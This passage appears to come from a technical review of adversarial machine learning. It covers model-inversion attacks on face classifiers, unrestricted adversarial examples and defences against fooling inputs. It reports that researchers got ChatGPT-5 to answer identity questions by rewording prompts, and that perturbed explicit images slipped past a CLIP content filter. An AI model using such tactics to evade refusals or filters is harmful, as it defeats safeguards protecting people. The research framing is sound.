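Peng and colleagues found that the gradient of the identity loss with respect to the pixels looks like noise, even when the generated picture is a clear face. They explain geometrically why the search still produces faces. If the code has k numbers and the image has d, the generator's Jacobian J is a d × k matrix. Each column gives the change in the image when one number in the code increases slightly. The columns span the tangent space of the generator's manifold, which is the set of all images it can produce.

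Write g for the gradient with respect to the pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the code is Jᵀg. A step of size η against it changes the image by approximately

−η J Jᵀ g.

This is a combination of the columns of J, so it lies in the tangent space. Jᵀ maps any part of g perpendicular to that space to zero, so back-propagation through the generator removes the off-manifold part of the gradient. Peng and colleagues call this implicit denoising.

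J Jᵀ is a projection only if the columns of J are perpendicular and have length 1. Otherwise it also favours directions in which the image changes most per unit of code. If the image changes three times as much per unit of code along one direction as along another, equal gradient components along the two move the image nine times as far along the first. The search may therefore mostly change whatever the generator varies most easily, such as lighting or hair.

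To measure how much of the gradient lies along the manifold, Peng and colleagues use a true perpendicular projection, P. Their alignment score is

‖Pg‖ / ‖g‖,

the cosine of the angle between the gradient and the tangent space. It is 1 for a gradient that lies entirely in the tangent space and 0 for one perpendicular to it. A random direction scores about √(k/d). For a code of 100 numbers and colour images of 64 × 64 pixels, this baseline is √(100 / 12,288), or about 0.090. A random direction is then about 85 degrees from the tangent space, with only 0.8% of its squared length inside it.

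The measured scores were only slightly higher than this. In one test, Peng and colleagues attacked a network trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and reconstructed 1,000 faces for each of 25 people. They ran the attack for 1,200 steps and recorded the alignment score every ten. The network's confidence in the target rose steadily, while the average alignment stayed low. They saw the same pattern with images of 224 × 224 pixels and a code of 512 numbers, where the random baseline is 0.058.

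The network's rising confidence therefore doesn't show that its gradient points towards realistic faces. Shamir and colleagues' adversarial perturbations also pointed off the manifold about as much as random directions do. If the score is roughly linear near the image, an alignment of 0.09 means that a search confined to the tangent space must move the image about 11 times as far as a pixel search to raise the score by the same amount. Larger changes are easier to see, which may be why tangent-space searches tend to alter the face visibly instead of adding invisible noise.

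The generator keeps the image looking like a face, but it doesn't ensure that the face becomes more like the target's. The classifier can still respond to the wrong features among the changes the generator allows. In the FuseDream example, a search over a generator's codes raised CLIP's score for "A photo of a cat" by recolouring a dog.

### Does alignment predict how much a network leaks?

Peng and colleagues proposed that a network is more vulnerable to inversion when its gradients are better aligned with the generator's manifold. To test this, they trained networks for better alignment by subtracting a multiple of the alignment score from the usual cross-entropy loss. For g, they used the sum of the gradients of all the logits. They estimated the tangent space with the decoder of a pretrained autoencoder whose code has 256 numbers, so the random baseline for the alignment score is √(256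 / 12,288), or about 0.144.

The table shows four versions of a face recognition network for 100 people. The last column gives the share of reconstructions that a second network labelled with the target's name. This second network was also trained on private photographs of those people.

| Version | Alignment score on training images | Accuracy on test photographs | Reconstructions given the target's name |
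|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.175 | 96.53% | 77.92% |
| Model A | 0.253 | 94.92% | 79.68% |
| Model B | 0.339 | 93.75% | 80.76% |
| Model C | 0.406 | 91.80% | 69.72% |

The alignment score nearly doubles from the ordinary network to model B, but the attack's success rises by less than three percentage points. The attack's success then falls sharply for model C. Peng and colleagues suggest that too much alignment harms the network's ability to generalise, which leaves less for an attack to recover. A different architecture showed the same rise and fall. The evidence for the hypothesis is fairly weak, because Peng and colleagues attacked each network only once and accuracy changed along with alignment.

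They got larger gains by changing the attack instead of the network. At each step, they averaged the gradient over 50 copies of the generated face, altered either by adding a little noise or by slight cropping, mirroring and slight rotation. Both methods raised the alignment score. For a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, another collection of celebrity faces, success rose from 81.51% to 83.76% with noise and to 93.76% with cropping, mirroring and rotation. In some low-resolution tests, noise made the attack slightly worse. Random changes like these also help in searches over pixels.

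All these success rates depend on how the second network classifies the reconstructions. Peng and colleagues also measured the distance between each reconstruction and the nearest private photograph, but in the low-resolution tests they computed it from the same network's features. Neither measure shows whether better-aligned gradients make the reconstructions more like the target or only more likely to be classified as the target by networks trained on the same photographs.

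### A realistic face can be the wrong face

Chen and colleagues explain that a search can overfit the network under attack and produce an image that only this network assigns to the target class. Researchers therefore check the image with a different, highly accurate network, which is meant to detect such images in place of a human observer. This check works only if the two networks make different mistakes, but many fooling images have transferred from one network to another.

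Ho and colleagues examined reconstructions that the attacked network labels as the target but the oracle labels as someone else. They call these reconstructions mathematically equivalent to Type I adversarial examples. Such an image fits that definition when compared with a real photograph of the target, because the network gives both the same label although their content differs. Since the equivalence follows from the definitions, it doesn't explain what in the image leads the network to label it as the target.

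They looked for evidence of adversarial features by testing how often the errors transfer to a second network. They used PPA to attack a ResNet18 trained on FaceScrub, which has 530 people, and kept the reconstructions that the oracle had rejected. InceptionV3, the second network, labeled 89.04% of these failures as the target person. For comparison, they randomly assigned FaceScrub names to the same number of ordinary photographs of people outside the dataset, and InceptionV3 gave only 0.94% of them the assigned name. The figures were 73.95% and 0.22% with a different second network, and 97.55% and 0% for a different attack on a network trained on CelebA.

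These results show that a second network trained on the same people is a poor check. They are weaker evidence that the reconstructions contain adversarial features, because there was no reason to expect the comparison photographs to resemble the people whose names they were assigned. The attack selects faces that the first network scores as similar to the target, and some of these may share the target's age, hair or face shape without being a convincing likeness. The second network must output one of 530 names, with no option for a stranger, so it could label a face as the target because of a partial resemblance. Photographs of real lookalikes, chosen for each target without optimisation, would make a stronger comparison.

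A second classifier can also reject good reconstructions. Some attacks train a network to turn a model's outputs back into its inputs. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) report in *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples* that the faces from one such attack resemble the originals to people, yet classifiers recognise less than 2% of them. They suggest that training for a small average pixel error leaves small mistakes in the details that classifiers rely on, and that these mistakes act like an adversarial perturbation.

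### Scoring the attacks again

Ho and colleagues replaced the second network with Gemini 2.0, a language model that accepts both pictures and text. They gave it each reconstruction with four real photographs of the target and asked whether the reconstruction showed the same person. They told it to allow for differences in ageing, lighting, hairstyles and glasses, and to answer only yes or no.

They used this judge to rescore 27 published setups, covering five attacks and four defences. In the 23 setups without a defence, the second networks had accepted 42% to 99% of the reconstructions. Gemini accepted 1.6% to 79.9%, although the average for one setup reached 80.7% when they repeated the scoring three times.

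In the setup with PPA and ResNet18, the second network accepts about 914 of every 1,000 reconstructions, but Gemini labels only 284 of the 1,000 as true. The network accepts about 268 of those 284 and about 645 of the 716 that Gemini labels as false.

In this setup, the second network accepts 645 of the 716 reconstructions that Gemini judged false, or 90%. The paper calls this the "false positive rate". Readers of an attack paper may care more about the share of reported successes that are wrong, which is 645 out of 914, or 71%. The table gives both figures for six setups, with counts per 1,000 reconstructions calculated from the published rates.

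| Setup | Accepted by second network | Judged true by Gemini | Accepted but judged false | False positive rate | Share of accepted judged false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ResNet18 | 914 | 284 | 645 | 90% | 71% |
| Faces, ResNet18, generator trained on art | 725 | 16 | 711 | 72% | 98% |
| Faces, VGG16, generator trained on CelebA | 987 | 737 | 261 | 99% | 26% |
| Dog breeds, ResNeSt101 | 820 | 746 | 155 | 61% | 19% |
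| Faces, ResNet101, no defence | 847 | 287 | 590 | 83% | 70% |
| Faces, ResNet101, negative label smoothing | 166 | 105 | 133 | 15% | 80% |

In the setup with the highest false positive rate, 99%, only about a quarter of the accepted faces are wrong, because most of the reconstructions are good. In the last two rows, a defence that changes the training labels lowers the false positive rate from 83% to 15%. But it also removes most of the true reconstructions that the second network would have accepted, so the share of accepted faces that are wrong rises from 70% to 80%.

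Similar success rates can also hide disagreement about individual faces. One attack on a VGG16 network had a success rate of 73% when judged by the second network and 70% when judged by Gemini. But the published error rates imply that, if Gemini's judgments are taken as correct, the second network wrongly accepted about 213 of every 1,000 faces and wrongly rejected about 177.

The choice of judge affects which defence looks best. One defence trains only the later layers on the private photographs, and another removes some of the shortcuts between layers. The second network accepts 34% of reconstructions under the first defence and 43% under the other, so the first seems safer. Gemini accepts 25% and 19%, which reverses the order.

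The generator's training data makes a large difference. With the same attack on the same VGG16 network, Gemini accepted 74% of the faces when the generator was trained on other people from CelebA, and 48% when it was trained on FFHQ, a different collection of faces. For another attack, Gemini accepted 34% with a generator trained on FFHQ and 1.6% with one trained on 1,336 artistic renderings of faces. Gemini may have rejected some of the latter faces because they looked like paintings. But a search over codes can only return images the generator can produce, and a generator trained on different pictures may not be able to produce anything close to the target.

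### How reliable is the new judge?

Gemini does well on real photographs. Ho and colleagues asked it whether a FaceScrub photograph showed the same person as a set of reference photographs. Its answer was yes 93.84% of the time when the person was the same and 4.41% of the time when the person was different. On CelebA, the figures were 94.88% and 8.25%. Rephrasing the question changed its results for reconstructions by a few percentage points, while choosing different reference photographs made little difference.

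Other models gave similar results on real photographs, although ChatGPT-5 refused to answer more than three-quarters of the questions until Ho and colleagues removed the wording about identity. For the first setup in the table, Gemini 2.5 accepted 29.08% of reconstructions and Gemini 2.0 accepted 28.37%. But the two versions may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is only weak evidence that both are right.

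Ho and colleagues also compared Gemini's judgments with people's. Four participants each judged 300 reconstructions from ten setups, and the researchers kept only the 215 on which at least three of the four agreed. Gemini accepted 95.16% of the reconstructions that people had accepted and 22.88% of those they had rejected. The second rate is about five times the rate at which Gemini accepts a real FaceScrub photograph of someone else.

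If these error rates applied to the setup with PPA and ResNet18, people would accept only about 76 of every 1,000 reconstructions, whereas Gemini accepted 284. This correction is very rough because Gemini's error rate clearly varies. For the generator trained on art, Gemini accepted only 1.6% of all reconstructions, far below 22.88%. Still, the errors suggest that 284 is more likely too high than too low.

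Human judgments aren't fully reliable here either. If the participants answered yes or no, they split two against two on the 85 discarded reconstructions, which were 28% of the total. Four people answering at random would split evenly 37.5% of the time. Many reconstructions were therefore ambiguous, and leaving them out makes Gemini's task easier.

In a second comparison with human judgement, Gemini had a false positive rate of 15.13% and the second network had one of 43.70%. This supports replacing the second network, but the rate calculated from Gemini's labels is higher than 43.70% in 22 of the 23 setups without a defence. Ho and colleagues don't describe the images used in this comparison, and they may have come from easier setups. The second network's scores are inflated, but it is uncertain by how much.

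Gemini was trained differently from the attacked networks, so their errors should transfer to it less often, but it isn't immune. Its 22.88% error rate on rejected reconstructions could come from partial resemblance, from adversarial features that do transfer, or from both. Ho and colleagues did not test an attack optimised to make Gemini accept reconstructions. The GHOST experiments make such an attack plausible, since optimised pictures made one multimodal model report absent objects and often misled another. If researchers tuned their attacks to raise Gemini's score, it could become unreliable in the same way as the second network. They could guard against this by regularly having people check a random sample of reconstructions.

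### The right picture with the wrong label

A search over codes can also start from a picture whose true class is known and look for a version that the classifier mislabels. In *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018) define an unrestricted adversarial example as any image that people can label but the classifier labels differently. This includes adversarial perturbations, but an unrestricted example doesn't have to be close to any existing photograph.

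Their generator, g(z, y), takes both a code z and the class y that it should draw. To make a 3 that a classifier labels "5", they search for a code that minimises the sum of three losses, with weights on the second and third:

1. −log f(5 | g(z, 3)), where f is the probability from the classifier under attack. This loss is small when the classifier is confident that the image is a 5.
2. A penalty on any number in the code that moves more than a small distance from its random starting value. Without it, many searches might end at the same image.
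3. −log c(3 | g(z, 3)), where c is the probability from a separate classifier trained along with the generator. This loss is small when that classifier still sees a 3.

The first loss is the identity loss from model inversion, with "5" as the target. An attacker trying to recover a 5 would see a low loss as progress, even though the generator is producing an image of a 3.

Song and colleagues used human checks throughout because they set no limit on the size of the change, so they couldn't assume that the true label stayed the same. Five online workers labelled each image, and the majority vote decided its label. Workers could answer "N/A" if the image wasn't legitimate or fitted no class. On real MNIST digits, the majority matched the dataset's label 99.6% of the time.

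Song and colleagues first attacked two classifiers with certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no small change can alter the label of certain images. For changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the proofs limit an attack's success to 35.0% of the training digits for one classifier and 5.8% for the other. They generated 1,000 misclassified images of each digit for each classifier. People gave 86.6% and 88.8% of these images the intended label, so most were real errors by the classifiers. The proofs remain valid, since they cover only small changes to existing images.

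The success rates don't measure how often these classifiers fail on ordinary digits, because every image came from a search for errors. The generator failed on the remaining 11% to 13% of images, where people saw something other than the intended digit. It did worst on 1s, where people confirmed only 48.3% and 57.3% of the images. Even a class-conditional generator, with an extra classifier checking its output, can produce the wrong class during a search for errors.

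The attack also fooled adversarially trained classifiers, succeeding 85.2% of the time on MNIST, 84.2% on photographs of house numbers and 91.1% on CelebA faces that the classifier had to label as male or female. The comparison attacks, which used small perturbations, succeeded 10.4%, 59.9% and 20.5% of the time, even though any wrong label counted as a success for them.

The generated digits were not perfectly realistic. When workers saw one next to a real digit, they picked out the generated one 76.8% of the time for one certified classifier and 78.2% for the other, compared with 50% for guessing. They did better, at 92.9% and 87.6%, when the altered image came from a perturbation attack strong enough to succeed about as often. Some of the generated images may lie slightly off the data manifold, which could partly explain why the classifiers got them wrong.

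Far fewer of these errors transferred to other classifiers than in the experiments with faces. Song and colleagues made images to fool one adversarially trained MNIST classifier, kept those whose class people had confirmed, and tested them on five other classifiers. These labelled between 77.1% and 95.1% of the images correctly. Adding a little optimised noise to the images lowered the range to between 63.0% and 84.9%.

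The second classifier's fixed set of labels may explain part of the difference. A clear picture of a 3 belongs to one of the ten digit classes, and most classifiers label it correctly. When a reconstructed face matches none of the 530 people, the classifier must still choose one of them, and the target may be the closest match. Testing the same faces on a network with a "none of these" option would show how many of the transferred errors come from this forced choice.

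## Can training make the class region fit the data?

The simplest remedy is to add a "none of these" label and train the classifier to use it. When Nguyen and colleagues tried this on their two networks, it failed on LeNet but worked surprisingly well on AlexNet.

### An extra class

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune evolved CPPN images against a trained network and added them to the training data in a new class for fooling images. They then trained a new network on the enlarged dataset and evolved more images to see whether they could fool it too.

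The LeNet experiment began with 6,000 fooling images, about as many as each digit had examples, and added 1,000 more in every later round. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set. Evolution still produced unrecognisable images that the newest network labelled as digits with 99.99% confidence. For AlexNet, a single round with 9,000 fooling images cut the median confidence for newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The fooling class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class, and retraining without this imbalance did not prevent fooling.

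Nguyen and colleagues suspect that CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. This is plausible because CPPNs produce smooth curves and exact repeats, which few photographs contain, while a digit is itself a few smooth strokes on a plain background. Nguyen's team also tested the retrained AlexNet on 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder, a kind of image it had never seen, and it labelled 45 of them as fooling images. The network had apparently learned to detect the drawing method, which made it hard to fool with an evolutionary search limited to CPPN images. But it also rejected pictures that people recognise, and this result doesn't imply that it would reject static.

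No collection of bad examples can cover the whole input space, so Rashid and colleagues built part of the rejection into the formula for the scores. Write G(x) for the list of numbers in the network's last hidden layer. In their method, PreLoad, an ordinary class c has the usual score, and the extra class has a score based on squares:

s(c) = w(c) · G(x) + b(c)

s(none) = w(none) · G(x)² + b(none)

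The "none" score squares each number in G(x) separately, and every entry of w(none) must be positive. An ordinary score can grow without limit only if G(x) does, and then the squares grow faster. For example, suppose G is a single number, the cat score is 3G, and the "none" score is 0.01G² − 5. At G = 10 the cat score is 30 and the "none" score is −4, but beyond about G = 302 the "none" score is higher.

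Rashid and colleagues prove that no ordinary class's probability can tend to 1 as an input moves away from the origin, whatever network produces G. For ReLU networks, under a mild condition like the one in the ReLU theorem, they also prove that the extra class ends up with the highest score in almost every direction. They don't establish how far from the origin this happens.

The PreLoad experiments measured how much random noise, multiplied by 10,000, a network accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of ordinary test images. Standard networks accepted nearly all of the noise, while PreLoad accepted none on any of five datasets. Adding an extra class with an ordinary, unsquared score was unreliable. On CIFAR-10, that version accepted 20% of the noise on average over five runs, with an error bar of 20 percentage points, which is consistent with one run accepting all of it and four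 accepting none.

These inputs lie far outside the pixel cube, so no camera or image file could produce them. For valid images, PreLoad relies on the 300,000 assorted pictures used to train its extra class. On six sets of unfamiliar images, two of them noise, a standard CIFAR-10 network accepted 51.1% on average and PreLoad accepted 6.0%. But a network with the extra class and the ordinary score accepted 5.7%, so the squares seem to add nothing here, and the assorted pictures probably account for the improvement. Rashid and colleagues leave training on adversarially perturbed images to future work. Their guarantee also doesn't prevent someone from finding an image inside the cube that PreLoad confidently accepts.

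### Enforcing low confidence

A classifier can also signal "none of these" by dividing its probability evenly among the ordinary classes. Hein and colleagues train for this with a method they call CEDA, which fills half of every training batch with noise images. Photographs get the usual cross-entropy loss. For a noise image, the loss is the logarithm of the largest class probability, which is lowest when all the classes are equally likely.

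A second method, ACET, makes the noise harder. Before each training step, it searches for the version of z that gets the highest confidence, changing each pixel value by at most 0.3, and trains on that version instead:

average over photographs of L(x, y) + average over noise of max log p(c | u),

where L is the cross-entropy loss, and the maximum covers every class c and every image u within 0.3 of z. The table gives the average confidence of three CIFAR-10 networks on various images. With ten classes, the lowest possible value is 10%.

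| Images | Ordinary training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 test photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Noise optimised for confidence | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
| House numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| Photographs of classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% |
| Adversarially perturbed CIFAR-10 photographs | 100.0% | 100.0% | 63.3% |

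CEDA lowers confidence on noise to the minimum, but a short search starting from the same noise raises it to 98.5%. Similarly, each retrained LeNet rejected the old fooling images, but a new search found others. ACET holds confidence at 11.2% under this kind of search, even though the test search ran for 200 steps and the training search for only 40. Its error rate on ordinary photographs was 8.44%, compared with 8.87% for ordinary training.

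ACET's protection depends on the kind of noise. Hein and colleagues tested it on scaled and clipped noise, which has a different texture from the blurred noise used in training. The ACET network for CIFAR-10 gave more than 95% confidence to only 3.4% of these noise images, but the network for house numbers did so for 50.2%. The search used to test ACET could also change each pixel value by at most 0.3, while the searches that produce fooling images usually have no such limit. The ReLU theorem still applies to networks trained with ACET.

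The fall to 63.3% on perturbed photographs is surprising because ACET never trained on any. But it is less useful than it sounds, because a randomly chosen perturbed photograph has lower confidence than a randomly chosen ordinary one only 51% of the time. Many of the perturbed photographs must therefore still have received very high confidence.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training photograph with the most damaging version an attack can find within a small limit. The classifier with two weights shows why this changes the class region. It gives the real input (1, 0) a score of 1 whether its weights are (1, 10) or (1, 0).

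Suppose an attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.2. In a linear classifier, the worst such change lowers the score by 0.2 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. With weights (1, 10), the drop is 2.2, which takes the score to −1.2 and flips the label. With (1, 0), the drop is 0.2 and the label stays the same. Adversarial training therefore favors (1, 0), which gives x₂ no weight.

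In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score with respect to the input is the list of weights, so the same change from (1, 10) to (1, 0) turns the gradient from pointing almost straight off the data manifold to pointing along it. Similarly, in any network, if moving off the manifold barely changes the score, the gradient has hardly any component in those directions, and an image search that follows it has to make mostly realistic changes. This is a reason to expect recognisable pictures from a robust classifier, although real networks may be robust in some off-manifold directions and not in others.

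Santurkar and others showed in 2019 that maximising a class's probability in a robust classifier can produce meaningful images. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, found the same for CLIP. One of their training methods, FARE, needs no labels. Write φ₀ for the original image encoder, which turns an image into a vector, and φ for the one being trained. For each ImageNet photograph x, the loss is

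max ‖φ₀(x) − φ(x + δ)‖²,

where δ changes each number in the image by at most 4/255. The trained encoder must therefore give every slightly altered photograph nearly the same vector that the original encoder gave the clean one. Because the vectors stay in place, the new encoder still works with CLIP's existing text encoder.

They then ran the same search on both encoders, with no penalty on noise and no random shifts. Starting from a noisy grey image, they changed the pixels until its vector pointed in nearly the same direction as a chosen photograph's. The search produced only noise with ordinary CLIP, but with robust CLIP it recovered the photograph's objects, colours and general structure, and sometimes even small lettering, from a vector of only 640 numbers. Different starting points gave pictures that differed mainly in small shifts or mirroring. Matching a caption's vector instead also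 gave recognisable pictures, though less realistic ones.

The search was the same for both encoders and used no regulariser, so the difference between the pictures must come from the adversarial training. This makes the pictures better evidence about the network than most feature visualisations are.

Robust CLIP also matched people's judgements of image similarity better than ordinary CLIP did. In one test, people had chosen which of two pictures looked more like a third. Ordinary CLIP matched their choices on 87.2% of the questions and robust CLIP on 90.6%. When an attacker could change the third picture by up to 4/255, these figures fell to 0.0% and 74.3%. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and it did so when these models classified objects. Robust CLIP also lost its advantage in the similarity test once both encoders had trained on judgements of this kind,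 when ordinary CLIP scored 95.4% and robust CLIP 95.3%.

This robustness is useful in content filters. Croce and colleagues built a simple filter that gives each picture the label of the most similar of 1,500 labelled examples. They then altered sexually explicit pictures by up to 8/255 to get them past the filter. It caught 4.2% of the altered pictures when it used ordinary CLIP and 75.0% when it used robust CLIP.

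However, adversarial training is far from making the class region fit the data. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reports that the best networks on RobustBench in August 2024 had a robust accuracy of 73.71% on CIFAR-10 and 42.67% on CIFAR-100 at the usual limit of 8/255. Class regions spread over fewer dimensions as robust accuracy rises, but Salvatore and colleagues found that most samples from these regions still look like noise.

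Adversarial training has two limitations that a stronger attack during training wouldn't remove. It only uses points close to photographs, so it doesn't directly constrain the classifier anywhere else. It also treats all small changes alike, whether or not they matter. Suppose x₂ is 0.05 for every real input in one class and −0.05 in the other, as in the earlier variant of the example. A positive weight w on x₂ then adds 0.05w to the correct class's score, but the attacker can subtract 0.2w. Training therefore pushes w towards zero even though x₂ identifies the class perfectly. If people judged by x₂, the classifier would be excessively invariant, a problem Jacobsen found to be worse in adversarially trained classifiers.

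### Modelling the input as well as the class

A generative classifier estimates p(x, class), so in principle it can reject any input with a low p(x). In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) tested this with flow models, which are invertible networks that compute the exact density they assign to an image. The researchers set a threshold on p(x) and treated everything below it as "non-image".

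It is difficult to get such a model to classify well. The paper's first CIFAR-10 model got only 56.8% of the test images right, because its training objective gives little weight to the class. Describing a CIFAR-10 image takes about 10,700 bits, at 3.47 bits per number, and knowing which of the ten classes it belongs to can save at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. A model can therefore almost ignore the class and still come close to the best possible score. Giving the classification loss extra weight raised accuracy to as much as 84.0% but made the density estimates slightly worse.

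They then attacked the classifier and its threshold together. A gradient-based attack got past both in only 3% to 6% of cases on CIFAR-10. They also tried the boundary attack, which needs only the model's answers. It starts from a real picture of the wrong class and moves towards the picture under attack, keeping the wrong label all the way. It succeeded every time on CIFAR-10, with changes of total length 0.13 or less, but never on MNIST. Testing with only the gradient-based attack would have made the CIFAR-10 model look fairly safe.

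To find out why the two datasets differed, Fetaya and colleagues gradually blended pictures from one class into pictures from another. On MNIST, p(x) fell sharply between the two pictures, and only 0.5% of the paths stayed above the threshold throughout. On CIFAR-10, all the blends stayed above the threshold, even though it rejected 21.4% of real test photographs. On average, the blends got a slightly higher p(x) than the real photographs at either end. Because the model gave high p(x) to images between the classes, the boundary attack could cross from one class to another without falling below the threshold.

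A blend of two images can have a higher probability density than a photograph because it lies closer to the centre of the distribution. Suppose images followed a bell curve with variance 1 in each of 3,072 dimensions. The log density at x would then be a constant minus ‖x‖²/2. A typical sample has a squared length of about 3,072, while the halfway point between two independent samples has about 1,536. The log density is therefore about 768 higher at the halfway point, although samples like it practically never occur. The centre, which corresponds to a uniform grey image, has the highest density of all. Photographs don't follow a bell curve, but the example shows that an input can have a high density without being typical. This may also help explain a finding by Nalisnick and others, cited by Fetaya and colleagues, that generative models can give another dataset a higher likelihood than the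 one they were trained on.

Fetaya and colleagues attribute the difference between the datasets to how much of an image its class determines. Knowing that a picture shows a 3 makes most of its pixels easy to predict, while knowing that it shows a cat leaves the pose, position and background open. They tested this explanation by replacing the black backgrounds of MNIST digits with CIFAR-10 photographs. The new model still recognised 98% of the digits, but its p(x) now failed on blended pictures, as it had on CIFAR-10.

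A better generative model might not be enough either. Fetaya and colleagues construct a case in which a model is almost perfect and an attacker can still fool it on nearly half the data. Consider two equally common classes in 3,072 dimensions:

- Nearly all of class 0 lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1. One millionth of it is spread through the ball inside the shell.
- Nearly all of class 1 lies between radius 2 and radius 3. One billionth of it is inside the ball.

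A point in the ball therefore belongs to class 0 with odds of 1,000 to 1. The model matches the distribution of class 1 exactly, but spreads class 0 evenly over the ball and the shell together. In so many dimensions, only about 10⁻¹²⁷ of that combined volume is in the ball. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure of how much two distributions differ, is less than 0.0002 between the model and the true distribution. Yet the model gives class 0 far too little probability inside the ball and labels points there class 1 with high confidence. An attacker can take any point in the shell, move it inwards by at most 0.1, and change the label. The estimated p(x) rises along the way, so rejecting inputs with low estimated p(x) won't catch the attack. The example is artificial and doesn't show that real images have this structure, but it rules out any general guarantee based only on how well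 a model fits the distribution.

Density may be easier to estimate from the network's internal values than from pixels. A softmax classifier already provides one candidate, the logarithm of the sum of exp(score) over all classes. Adding the same constant to every score changes this quantity but not the class probabilities, so training can use it to record how familiar an input is. In joint energy-based models, it serves as an estimate of log p(x), up to a constant. Rashid and colleagues tested a related method that fine-tunes a classifier to give this quantity higher values on familiar images than on unfamiliar ones. On CIFAR-10, the method accepted only 15.6% of unfamiliar images, but it accepted all of the noise inputs scaled up by 10,000. This is expected when scores grow with distance, since larger scores make an input seem more familiar.

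They also tested a method that fits a mixture of bell curves to the last hidden layer. It rejected all the distant noise but accepted 38.0% of the realistic unfamiliar images, so a method that works far from the data can evidently fail closer to it.

### Combining several resolutions

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tried to make a classifier robust without adversarial training. Their classifier receives four copies of each image at once, at widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, all stretched back to full size. Each copy also gets random noise, a small random shift, and slight changes in contrast and colour. To fool the classifier, a pattern has to work at several resolutions and despite the random changes.

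They also made use of the network's middle layers. By training a simple classifier on the output of each layer, they found that an attack that changes the final label from "dog" to "car" leaves most of the earlier layers still indicating "dog". They combined these answers with a rule called CrossMax, which prevents a single extreme answer from deciding the result:

1. From each predictor's scores, subtract that predictor's highest score.
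2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any predictor gives the class.
3. For each class, take the median over the predictors, or the third-highest value when the predictors are layers of one network.

Suppose three predictors give "cat" and "dog" the scores (5, 1), (4, 2) and (0, 20), and an attack has fooled the third. The average score is 3 for cat and about 7.7 for dog, so averaging wrongly picks dog. After step 1 the scores are (0, −4), (0, −2) and (−20, 0), and step 2 changes nothing here. The medians are 0 for cat and −2 for dog, so CrossMax correctly picks cat.

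Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks and reported a robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They reported 78% and 51% after adding light adversarial training. The 72% figure came from only 128 test images, so chance alone could move it by about 8 percentage points in either direction.

A much larger problem is that the standard attacks didn't work properly on this classifier. They follow gradients, and random noise makes each gradient unreliable. The median also lets only one predictor at a time affect a class's combined score, so the gradient contains no information about the others. Researchers call this gradient masking. The network seems robust because the attack fails to find harmful changes that do exist. Fort and Lakshminarayanan did use a version of the attacks designed for random defences, and they thought CrossMax was very unlikely to cause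 masking.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) found severe masking from both the randomness and the way the classifier combines predictions. The researchers adapted their attacks to the defence, which can mean averaging the gradient over many random draws or replacing an awkward step with a smoother one. Under the same limit of 8/255, robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. These figures correct an earlier version of the report, in which a bug made the perturbations ten times too large.

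Fort and Lakshminarayanan found that simple gradient attacks on their classifier changed pictures in ways that people could understand, and they proposed that a model whose attacks typically look meaningful will also be robust. The robust accuracy of 11% is strong evidence against using such pictures to test robustness. They show only the changes that one search found, and a stronger search may find changes that people can't recognise as anything. Croce and colleagues checked robust CLIP more carefully. They confirmed that large enough perturbations reduced its robust accuracy to zero, and that an attack that doesn't use gradients did no better than one that does. If gradient masking had been protecting the model, at least one of these checks would probably have revealed it.

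### Which inputs each remedy covers

Each remedy helps with some of the inputs that ordinary classifiers get wrong but does little for the others. In the table, a dash means the experiments described here don't show whether the remedy helps.

| Remedy | Inputs far outside the pixel range | Noise-like images | Small perturbations of photographs | Realistic pictures of unfamiliar things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
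| PreLoad's extra class | rejected, with a proof | mostly rejected if not optimised | — | mostly rejected, after training on assorted pictures |
| ACET | still confident | low confidence near the training noise | confidence falls for some | little change for similar photographs |
| Adversarial training | still confident | searches sometimes give recognisable pictures instead | up to about 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024 | — |
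| Generative classifier | — | random images rejected | fails on CIFAR-10 | may get a higher likelihood than familiar ones |
| Multi-resolution ensemble | — | simple searches give recognisable pictures | 11% accuracy on CIFAR-10 | — |

One could, for instance, add PreLoad's extra class to an adversarially trained network, which would give the proof for distant inputs and some robustness near photographs. But neither method offers a guarantee for images that are within the pixel range but not close to a photograph, and most valid images are of this kind. Any protection there depends on the training examples and on how hard someone searches for inputs that fool the network.

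None of these methods directly addresses a clear picture of a truck that the classifier labels "cat", because a truck is a familiar input. Li and colleagues' check on the joint probability p(x, cat) was meant to catch such errors, but Fetaya and colleagues show why it seldom works. With ten classes, a model can assign 99.999% probability to the right label when log p(x | class) is only about 14 higher for that class than for the others. The log-likelihoods of images run into the thousands and vary between images by much more than 14. When Fetaya and colleagues paired test images with the most likely wrong label, the likelihoods were nearly the same as with the correct one. The joint probability of a truck labelled "cat" can therefore fall within the normal range for real cats, so the check would miss the error.
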